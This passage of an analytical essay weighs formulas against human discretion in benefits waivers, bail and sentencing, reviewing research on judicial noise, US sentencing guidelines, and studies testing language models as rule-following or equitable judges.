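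In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money that benefits recipients and that they have a legal right to receive. He declared the regulations on database and bank checks invalid, ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices, and allowed new evidence on appeal. The databases were out of date, and both sides accepted that they were unreliable. The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means available, and warned that a narrower meaning of income could raise the scheme's cost by up to R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that so large a scheme needs safeguards against fraud, but found that these checks served to keep eligible people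 out and save money.

The judgment gives little support to the claim that these decisions cannot be fully written into code. Twala objected to leaving officials an "unfettered" choice when the two checks disagreed, and he did not ask for more discretion. He replaced a bad definition with better ones, which a program could partly apply by looking for monthly deposits. But the program could not determine from a bank statement whether a brother who sends R700 each month has a legal duty to do so, so somebody has to ask.

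The Department of Social Development disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal, as it announced in *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government put the cost of expanding the grant at up to R139 billion a year, and that a judge asked whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the organisations that brought the case claimed in court that the databases wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that 99% of appeals failed. The court had still not given judgment on 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that about 8 million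 people were receiving the grant and that the government had extended it to March 2028.

### Reading the letter

Nguyen's argument concerns data that an institution combines across many people. Stephen Downes replied that anyone who looks at a specific person in a specific context recovers the nuance. When Nguyen wrote, recovering it usually required a human reader. Databases often had a box for notes, but Nguyen observes from entering students' grades that institutions collected the notes and ignored them because nobody could add them up.

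A language model can read the notes, including the woman's two-page letter, so staff no longer have to discard the detail before the decision. This removes much of the argument from portability. In South Africa, a language model could read an applicant's explanation of each deposit, or ask for one. Many of the mistakes Twala described were the kind that one question would have caught.

The model still has only what someone wrote down. A claimant who is ashamed of needing help may not mention skipping meals, and a visitor who saw the empty kitchen would know more than anyone reading the claimant's letter. Text is also harder to verify than a bank balance. An agency with 8 million recipients can't phone a doctor about each one, and once people learn that mentioning a dying relative helps a claim, some will do so falsely. If the agency responds by demanding medical records and messages to relatives,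 claimants give up privacy to supply context, as drivers do when they let an insurer record them.

Giving a model more detail about a case helps least with the problem of a common scale. However much information the model is given, it still outputs "waive" or "recover", and how it weighs mercy against fairness still depends on its training and instructions. A critic of the arrears formula could at least find the 0.20 and ask who had agreed to it.

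## How accurate and consistent human judgement is

If an office rejects the arrears formula, its officials must decide instead, and this helps claimants only if the officials judge well. Psychologists have compared people's forecasts with those of simple formulas for nearly a century, and people have usually done no better than the formulas and often worse. For decisions that no later event can prove right or wrong, such as the length of a prison sentence, researchers have mostly had to check whether people agree with one another.

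### The formula and the broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, someone considers the facts and forms an opinion, while in the statistical method, a formula combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and the formula nearly always did at least as well.

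His question was about combining facts, not gathering them. In one early comparison, psychiatric staff and an equation both predicted which patients would benefit from shock therapy. The equation was clearly more accurate, even though the staff also decided afterwards who had improved. But some of the equation's inputs were impressions of the kind psychiatrists form in their daily work. Similarly, a benefits office might need an official to judge how ill a claimant's father is, even if a formula would make better use of that judgement than the official would.

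Meehl also gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the equation, because the injury will keep him at home and broken legs are too rare for the equation to include.

Meehl didn't think the broken leg example justified departing from formulas freely. A broken leg is easy to verify, and everybody agrees on what follows from it. The special facts that clinicians cite are usually less certain, and people who look for exceptions tend to find too many. This makes the woman nursing her father a difficult case. His illness may not much change the chance that she falls behind with her rent, so it may not be a reason to override the formula's prediction of arrears. It still matters because the regulation's test is hardship, which the formula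 doesn't predict.

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl later answered this kind of objection by pointing out that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers over a revolver with five. Allport's objection has force when a decision-maker knows something more about the individual, but only if that knowledge improves the forecast.

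Clinicians' judgement doesn't usually seem to be more accurate than statistical prediction. Meehl cited a meta-analysis of 136 studies in the 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He said that no more than 5% of the studies favoured the clinician. In many of the others, the two methods were about equally accurate.

The evidence on crime was weaker than this record suggests. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the systematic reviews that favoured structured methods, and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgement and that 89% of the underlying studies had serious flaws. Many of these studies treated legal decisions as forecasts, although a judge who releases someone hasn't necessarily predicted that the person won't offend. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are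 risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, then combined 31 studies that did make the direct comparison, covering 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools predicted violent, sexual and any offending better than unstructured judgement did, even after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies.

Such tools can outperform people and still make many mistakes. According to Palo Alto University, about 91% of violence tools' low-risk ratings prove correct, but only about 41% of the people they rate as high risk go on to commit a violent offence. Some tools don't outperform people. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial product with more than 130 undisclosed inputs, about more than a million defendants. *Psychological AI* points out that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

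### Bail in New York

New York City judges decide whether to release a defendant by predicting whether that person would fail to appear in court (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a predictive model on past bail cases and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. In another, the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

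Such a comparison has two difficulties. First, researchers see outcomes only for people whom judges released. Judges may have noticed something in the courtroom that is missing from the files, so the defendants they detained may be riskier than released ones with the same record.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants, and the lenient one releases 900 while the strict one releases 800. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and let the model detain the 100 it rates riskiest. The lenient judge released the other 800, so their outcomes are on record. If 80 of them missed a hearing, compared with 100 of the strict judge's 800, the model chose better than the strict judge. This comparison still can't test the model on people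 whom even lenient judges detained.

Second, judges may have aims that the model leaves out. They may accept more missed hearings because they care especially about violent crime or racial inequity. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. But they could check only for aims that the data reflect. A judge might release a mother for the sake of her small children, even though she is fairly likely to miss a hearing. The model would count this as a bad forecast, though the judge may have forecast correctly and decided that the children mattered more.

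In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) developed a test for prediction mistakes that makes some allowance for judges' private information and differing aims. A judge fails only if no aims or information of the permitted kinds could explain the pattern of releases. At least 20% of the New York judges failed, and some who passed may also predict badly. Rambachan also estimated that algorithms would improve on the judges in the decisions where these mistakes occur, which is a narrower claim than that algorithms should decide bail.

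Both results come from simulations with carefully built models. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), two of Kleinberg's co-authors, acknowledge that some algorithms already used in the justice system are no more accurate than judges and that some cause harm. Judges can also override a model's advice, so the actual gains may be smaller or larger than the simulated ones.

### Noise and how to measure it

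No later event will show that a four-year sentence should have been three. But researchers can give several judges the same case and see how far they differ. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, use the word for unwanted variation between decisions in cases that are alike. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that gives three different readings in a minute is noisy. Both faults add to the total error:

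average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors are spread, measured by their standard deviation. An organisation needs to know the right answers to measure bias, but it can measure noise without them by running what Kahneman calls a noise audit, in which people who do interchangeable jobs judge the same cases separately.

Suppose two officials at the invented benefits office each decide how much of a 900 debt to recover in the same two files:

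| | Woman nursing her father | Man with earlier arrears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Official B | 700 | 500 | 600 |

B is harsher overall, and each official's average is 100 away from the joint average of 500. This difference is level noise. But B is harsher than A towards the woman and more lenient towards the man. After allowing for each official's general severity and the average for each file, every figure in the table is still 150 away from the figure expected. This remaining difference is pattern noise. Total noise is the square root of 100² + 150², or about 180. Telling B to be more lenient would reduce the level noise but not the pattern noise, which is often larger, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise*. The same person also judges differently when tired or in a hurry. To measure this occasion noise, the office would have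 to give an official the same file twice.

In the most famous audit, a national survey reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) asked 208 American federal judges to choose sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by more than three and a half years on average, according to an essay by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein that Wladawsky-Berger (2021) discusses. Kahneman told UBS that sentences for a single case could range from 15 days to 15 years. The judges read short descriptions and nobody went to prison, so they may have been less careful than in court.

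Noise also occurs outside courts, including when scientists rate published research. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that ratings depended more on the rater than on the paper. The measured sources of bias explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

Noise is hard to challenge because it doesn't show in any single decision, as Kahneman said in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. The woman who has to repay 700 might find nothing wrong with B's reasons. She would have to see A's decision on the same file to know how much depended on which official decided it. Even then, the difference wouldn't prove that either official was wrong. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* distinguishes differences between judges from unwarranted disparity, because judges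 need discretion to do justice in a particular case.

### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Real cases are harder to audit because normally only one person decides each. In their study of bail in Harris County, which includes Houston, Manchanda and colleagues therefore compared similar cases. The 22,361 cases they studied involved some of the more serious minor charges. Most people arrested there for minor offences go free without a hearing, and magistrates see only certain groups, such as those accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while on release.

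For each magistrate, the researchers used a computer to find all the small decision trees that matched past rulings about as well as the best tree did. The best tree matched between 61% and 99% of rulings, depending on the magistrate. The researchers called a case unexplainable if none of that magistrate's trees matched the ruling, and about 18% of cases were unexplainable. Removing these cases was bound to raise the trees' accuracy, which then reached at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

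The magistrates relied on different facts. Age was important in the models of all 21, earlier warrants in those of 19, and whether the defendant was African American in those of 12. That doesn't prove that those 12 magistrates considered race, since race may stand in for something the database lacks. The 94% disagreement between two magistrates over defendants aged 24 or younger is between the trees fitted to their decisions, because the two never ruled on the same file.

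To measure consistency, Manchanda and colleagues took a case, found a similar one from the same magistrate and another from a different magistrate, and checked whether the rulings matched. They describe the 55% agreement between different magistrates as close to random guessing, but that would be true only if magistrates refused half the time. Two magistrates ruling at random, each with the overall refusal rate of 82.5%, would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), so the 76% agreement between one magistrate's own rulings shows only modest consistency. The 55% is below this chance level, probably because some magistrates are much stricter than others. For example, if one magistrate refused 95% of the time and another 55%, both at random, they would agree in about 55% of cases.

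The defendants were matched only on recorded facts, so a magistrate may have had good reason to treat two similar defendants differently. But unrecorded facts should also reduce the agreement between one magistrate's own rulings, so they can't easily explain why agreement between magistrates is so much lower, unless different magistrates also receive different kinds of cases. They do to some extent, since a model given the facts of a case correctly guessed which magistrate had heard it 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance.

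The unexplainable cases, which the researchers traced to wrong or missing data, best show why context matters. In one of the 100 files they read, the defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere. The record of a missed hearing counts against him, but the explanation removes most of its significance, as the broken leg does in the cinema example. In another pair of files, two defendants faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, and the magistrate released only the one whose violence had been less severe. The court could add a box for severity to its form, but it would be harder to add one for every innocent reason to miss a hearing.

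These files show that magistrates respond to facts that a formula based on the database would miss. They don't show how often, because the researchers didn't report how many of the 100 involved context and how many were wrong entries. Nor did they report reading a sample of explained files for comparison. Most hearings probably produce some detail that isn't in a database, so anyone who already knows that a ruling is unusual may find a reason for it in almost any file. The study also lacked data on whether released defendants came back to court, so we can't tell whether a magistrate who believed the story about custody elsewhere judged well.

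### A grid for sentences

The United States had already tried to codify part of judges' discretion in a book of rules. In the early 1970s, federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the maximum for the offence. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) cites a case from a 1974 study in which a defendant who received three years from one judge would have received twenty from another. In 1984 Congress created a commission to write the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in 1987.

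The Guidelines centre on a grid with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. Suppose a man robs a shop. Robbery starts at level 20, carrying a gun adds 5, and pleading guilty usually takes off 3, which puts him on row 22. The range for that row is 41 to 51 months in prison if he has no record, and 84 to 105 months if he has the worst kind. The judge could choose any sentence within the range, but needed a recognised reason to go outside it.

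Judges became modestly more consistent after the Guidelines. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The percentage fell faster than the number of months because sentences had become longer. Another study that Yang cites found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the Guidelines and 1.24% after. Both shares are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes.

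In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the mandatory federal sentencing Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Later rulings gave judges still more freedom. Yang found that a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average served an extra 2.6 months before *Booker* and an extra 5.3 months after the later rulings. In the published version (2014), which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang also concludes that disparities doubled. In a Boston courthouse, some judges did not use the new freedom and continued to sentence below the Guidelines range in about 16% of cases, while others went below it in up to 53%.

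The return of disparity is good evidence that the grid had been reducing it. But smaller differences between judges don't mean that sentences were closer to what offenders deserved. Suppose judges are right on average, but their sentences for the same case have a standard deviation of 5 months. If a grid removes that variation but makes every sentence 6 months too long, the average squared error rises from 25 to 36. In a 2010 survey, 75% of judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% chose the mandatory ones. Judges aren't neutral about their own powers, but they had used both systems.

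The grid also did not constrain decisions made before sentencing. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) points out that a defendant's row depends on charging, plea bargaining and findings of fact, all of which involve discretion. Studies that compare sentences only after adjusting for the recommended one therefore miss any unfairness in how the defendant reached that row. Yang found signs that prosecutors decided whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum sentence partly based on which judge had the case. Two people who had done the same thing could face different charges and end up in different rows, and a judge who followed the grid exactly would give them different sentences.

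## Language models as judges of open-ended standards

The American sentencing grid made judges more consistent by leaving them fewer facts to weigh. A language model might make decisions more consistent while still considering all the circumstances, because it could read the letter in the invented benefits case without anyone first defining "hardship". It then matters how the model weighs a rule against the circumstances when the two support different results. Since 2025, legal scholars have tested this partly by giving models the same cases that other researchers had given to human judges.

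### A war-crimes appeal

The first of these cases came from an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, which gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The experiment varied whether the briefs portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether an earlier decision supported the lower court's ruling or went against it. This made four versions of the case, and each judge saw only one. Since the rest of the file was the same, a difference in the judges' decisions between versions that is larger than chance would produce must come from the portrayal or the precedent.

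Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared how 31 judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same appeal. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to the precedent, although a group of law professors had predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect. The students did the reverse. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, and found that it decided much as the students had.

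| | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | Little or none | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | Little or none |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Little or none |

Posner and Saran called the model a formalist, meaning that it applies the stated legal rule without regard to sympathy, fairness or consequences. The comparison included only 31 judges across four versions, so about eight judges decided each version, and one judge's change of mind would move its result by about 12 percentage points. Spamann and Klöhn also described the precedent as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been reading the law well, though that wouldn't explain why the defendant's character mattered.

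Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They prompted it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another version, explicitly told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o's responses acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that formalism is embedded in the model's "architecture". The experiment can't support that, because the students showed the same pattern and don't have a language model's architecture.

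Posner gave a better explanation in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. AI systems learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, and law students learn from much the same texts. A judge who pities a defendant will still write an opinion about precedent, so a model trained on such opinions learns only the stated reasons.

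### One accident under a rule and under a standard

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a type of case that allows a direct comparison between a rule and a standard. When a car accident involves several American states, a court must first choose which state's law applies. Under the older rule, it applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under the modern standard, it applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, so the judge must weigh the place of the crash against where the parties live and their other links to each state.

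Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. They told some judges that the court was in Wyoming, which keeps the rule, and others that it was in South Dakota, which uses the standard. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the parties shared a home state. The study also varied which side the facts made more sympathetic. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. Sympathy had no detectable effect. In a 2023 summary, they added that judges who should have applied the standard tended to follow the older rule, and that judges leaned somewhat towards the plaintiff under both.

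When Posner and Saran gave the case to language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. According to press accounts, the judges chose correctly 52% of the time, about the rate expected from picking at random between Kansas and Nebraska.

Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but conceded that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. That caution is fair in general but explains little about the accident case. Sympathy didn't affect the judges' decisions, and those with the most discretion tended to fall back on a rule their state had abandoned, which is hard to see as mercy. The accident case therefore supports the models more than the war-crimes appeal does, though only on a technical question with two possible answers.

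The waiver request is quite different from both cases. In the war-crimes appeal, the sympathetic facts were legally irrelevant, so it was correct to ignore them. Under the benefits regulation such facts are relevant, and an official who ignored the dying father would be misapplying the word "hardship". Even a strict formalist should therefore read the woman's letter with care. Formalism would hurt her if the model mistook the 1,200 limit in the guidance for the law itself. It would also hurt people in the situation Aristotle had in mind, where a clear law gives the wrong result.

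### Law or justice

Katz and Zamir (2026) tested that situation more directly in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments with short written cases in which a legal rule could conflict with justice. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, made about 50,000 decisions in total.

The people balanced the two considerations, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the rule. Suppose the benefits regulation required officials to recover every overpayment. Some officials would enforce it but still look for a way to spare the woman, and others who were free to do justice would still give the regulation some weight. On these findings,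 a model would make her pay if told to follow the law and let her off if told to do what was just. One sentence in the prompt would decide her case and every similar one, perhaps without the manager who typed it realising.

Having to give reasons or seeing earlier decisions affects what people decide, but had little effect on the models. The models became somewhat less formalist when prompted either to consider how sympathetic the parties were or to predict what a judge would decide, but they remained far more rigid than the human participants.

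When the other party to a contract is in real hardship, people sometimes waive their rights or even share the loss. In work described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, Katz also found that GPT-4o almost never shared the loss and treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally right. This doesn't fit neatly with the finding that models drop the rule when told to do justice. Perhaps the model treats keeping a promise as a matter of justice, in which case an instruction to be fair would not help the party in trouble.

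Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim found a similar failure to balance in moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where saving several people means causing the death of one. The economist Alvin Roth (2026) reproduced their abstract in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*. OpenAI's o3-mini followed an instruction to decide by duty whatever the consequences, but did not weigh duty against consequences when told to. GPT-4 decided by consequences and essentially ignored the instruction about duty. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model from another company, came closest to the human answers. The inability to balance therefore seems to vary from model to model and may not be a permanent feature of the technology.

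### Better law or missing equity

Commentators have read these results in opposite ways. A Washington Post piece on the first study, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, said the judges' behaviour shows either their "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom", and perhaps both.

The argument for using the models rests on legality. A claimant can read the regulation, but she can't know in advance whether the official will like her. Sympathy may also depend on how well she writes or how much she reminds the official of a relative. Spamann and Klöhn, who designed the war-crimes experiment, simply treated the effect of sympathy as bias. Schauer's warning about the mistakes people make when they are free to depart from a rule also applies.

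Posner and Saran argued instead that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that "would produce bad outcomes from a moral, social, or policy standpoint", a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton (2025) quotes. Their evidence that GPT-4o judged worse than the professionals was that it decided like a student, and few people think students make better judges. But practice improves judgement most reliably when people find out whether they were right, and appeal judges seldom do. The students may have followed the precedent because they were inexperienced, or because they took more care.

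A likeable defendant is also a poor test of equity. No legislator would have added an exception for defendants who make a good impression, so judges who go easier on them aren't correcting an omission in the law. Katz and Zamir's results are stronger evidence that the models lack equity, because in their cases the rule conflicts with justice. Even in those cases, there are no established correct answers for judging which of the human compromises were good.

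Katz and Zamir found that the models' decisions also varied far less than the human ones. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, examined this kind of uniformity using reasonableness, perhaps the most common standard in American law. They asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. The models' answers mostly stayed within the human range but clustered much more tightly. On the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours, as if the standard were a fixed rule.

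Some of the typical answers differed a good deal:

| Reasonable amount | Median person | Median model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Waiting for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Barring a former employee from working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

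Patel and colleagues describe the models as more favourable to government, and perhaps to corporations, than people are. For at least two of the answers, the models may instead have been recalling a legal rule when the question asked for a judgement. American immigration law generally allows 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. The researchers also told the models to answer with a number and no reasoning, which left little room for weighing anything. An office that replaced its officials with one such model would remove most of the noise between decisions, but it would give every claimant the same 90 days even if that was a poor answer.

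### Newer models on real criminal cases

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash belong to earlier generations, so their formalism may not describe the models that an office would buy now. The best evidence on later models comes from a different kind of test, *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote up three judgments: the court's actual decision, one that applied the statute and ignored the circumstances, and one that argued from the story on grounds that the law doesn't support.

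Suppose a man stole food for his children. The court might have suspended his sentence, while the second judgment sends him to prison for the usual six months and the third acquits him because he meant well. A model reads the evidence, the statutes and some comparable precedents without seeing the outcome, and gives its own judgment. A formula then finds which of the three it is closest to in the type of outcome and the length of the sentence. The percentages that Tu and colleagues report for 128 test cases come to these numbers:

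| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the bare statute | Closest to unsupported grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four are commercial models, and their answers were usually closest to what the court had done. Most of their mistakes were formalist, with 39 of 53 leaning towards the statute, though Gemini's split of seven misses against five could easily be chance. The other three models, which anyone can download and run, erred more often in the opposite direction, and a benefits office might find that more alarming.

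These results are encouraging, but they don't refute those of Katz and Zamir. Most criminal statutes let a court choose among several sentences, so it can usually consider the circumstances without departing from the law. The test also includes no instruction that sets law against justice. It treats each court's decision as correct, although another judge might have given the same offender a sentence twice as long. The court recordings or footage were public, so some of the cases might have been in a model's training data, even though the names were changed for the test.

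Tu and colleagues also built a system around Qwen, the weakest of the models except Gemma. Separate agents establish the facts before another decides, and the system includes notes on what courts have done in similar circumstances. The share of cases in which Qwen came closest to the court rose from 55% to 85%. Without the notes, the system's errors shifted towards applying the statute alone. How formalist a model is therefore depends partly on what its users give it to read, and an office can change that more easily than it can change the model.

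### Whether the wording decides the case

In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model whether installing a sunken trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The answer didn't determine the case, but he wrote that he had first found the idea of consulting one ludicrous and had since moved to a "pretty firm 'maybe'". In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, whether to interpret a phrase or to decide a whole case.

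One difficulty is that a model's interpretations can be unstable. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that changing the format of a question can change how a model interprets a legal text. In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden (2025) likewise found models highly sensitive to the prompt and to counterarguments. They conclude that a judge who uses a model still faces much the same theoretical choices, because someone has to frame the question.

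This can be true even if models are less noisy than people, as the finding suggests. Suppose the office submits the woman's letter a hundred times and the model answers "waive" every time. If her neighbour has the same troubles but describes them in a different order, the model might answer "recover" a hundred times. Auditors who only resubmitted the same letter would find perfect consistency. It would be better to rewrite each letter several ways, without changing the facts, and count how often the answer changed.

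Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that good legal argument could sway every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*. This is partly a virtue, because judges are supposed to respond to good arguments. But a claimant with an adviser would do better than one with the same facts and no help. The same is true with human officials, and an office would need to test both the model and its officials to know which produces the wider gap between these claimants.

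Even a stable answer might be poor evidence of what a law means. Newsom was interested in ordinary meaning, the way people normally use a word. A model's answer reflects both how the word appears in its training text and how a company later trained the model to respond, and a judge who reads the answer can't separate the two. John Rizner, who works for a legal software company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model for legal work means choosing among competing philosophies of contract. He recommends that lawyers disclose which model and prompt they used, and that parties who expect to rely on AI consider naming a "model of record" in advance.

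Developers also choose between rules and judgement when they write principles for their models. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2026, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because no one can write rules for every situation and a model that follows them rigidly can produce bad results. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, where a mistake would be so grave that predictability matters more than getting every case right. Both parts of this reasoning would be familiar to Kaplow and Schauer. But principles for a model's general conduct don't determine how it will read a particular regulation, and a benefits office may use its prompt to instruct the model to apply the guidance to the letter.

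Models also apply a rule differently when it is part of a long rulebook. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked models to judge whether an AI system's reply broke a rule. In one reply, the system told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old's sleep and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the same rule inside OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how OpenAI's models should behave. Every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew, and the models nearly always became more lenient. Clearer rules and further training helped, but prompting the models to reason in a structured way did not reliably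 help. An office that tested its model on the waiver regulation alone could therefore get different decisions after adding the rest of the benefits manual.

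## What a machine's advice does to the official who decides

By far the most popular way to use algorithms in decision-making is to have them advise an official who then decides, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The official remains formally in charge but can sign a recommendation without opening the file, and so may no longer weigh the case.

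Suppose the invented benefits office shows its official the score of 0.37 for the woman nursing her father, with a recommendation to recover the 900. The official might ignore the advice, or accept it without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. The official might also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, for example about people who claim benefits, which is called selective adherence. Or the official might read the letter carefully but start to treat the risk of rent arrears as the main question and the claimant's exhaustion as a side issue. Officials would find this last effect the hardest to notice in themselves, because they would still be reading, thinking and deciding.

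### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. The law recommended release without cash bail for people with low or moderate scores, but judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason. Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

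Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites Albright's work as evidence that risk scores can widen racial gaps in detention. But Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in Kentucky once she allowed for different trends between regions. Unequal overrides are a good reason to suspect prejudice, but they don't prove it, because two defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge sees and the score leaves out.

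Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that people with high scores then received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but reoffending did not clearly fall. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that judges often departed from the score's advice and that its influence declined over time. If automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, had been growing, the score's influence should have increased.

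When judges departed from the advice, they tended to be lenient towards young offenders. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but courts have long treated young people as less to blame. The judges were still weighing the case here, because they considered blame as well as the risk that the score measured. But they also departed from the advice towards longer sentences for Black offenders. Their freedom to consider what the score omitted may also have allowed prejudice to affect their decisions.

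### A randomised trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether the judge at a first bail hearing would see a risk score, so they did not have to separate the score's effects from other changes at the time, as studies of a new law must. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and about eight facts about a person's criminal history to rate the risk of missed hearings, new crime and new violent crime. A further formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, with no money paid.

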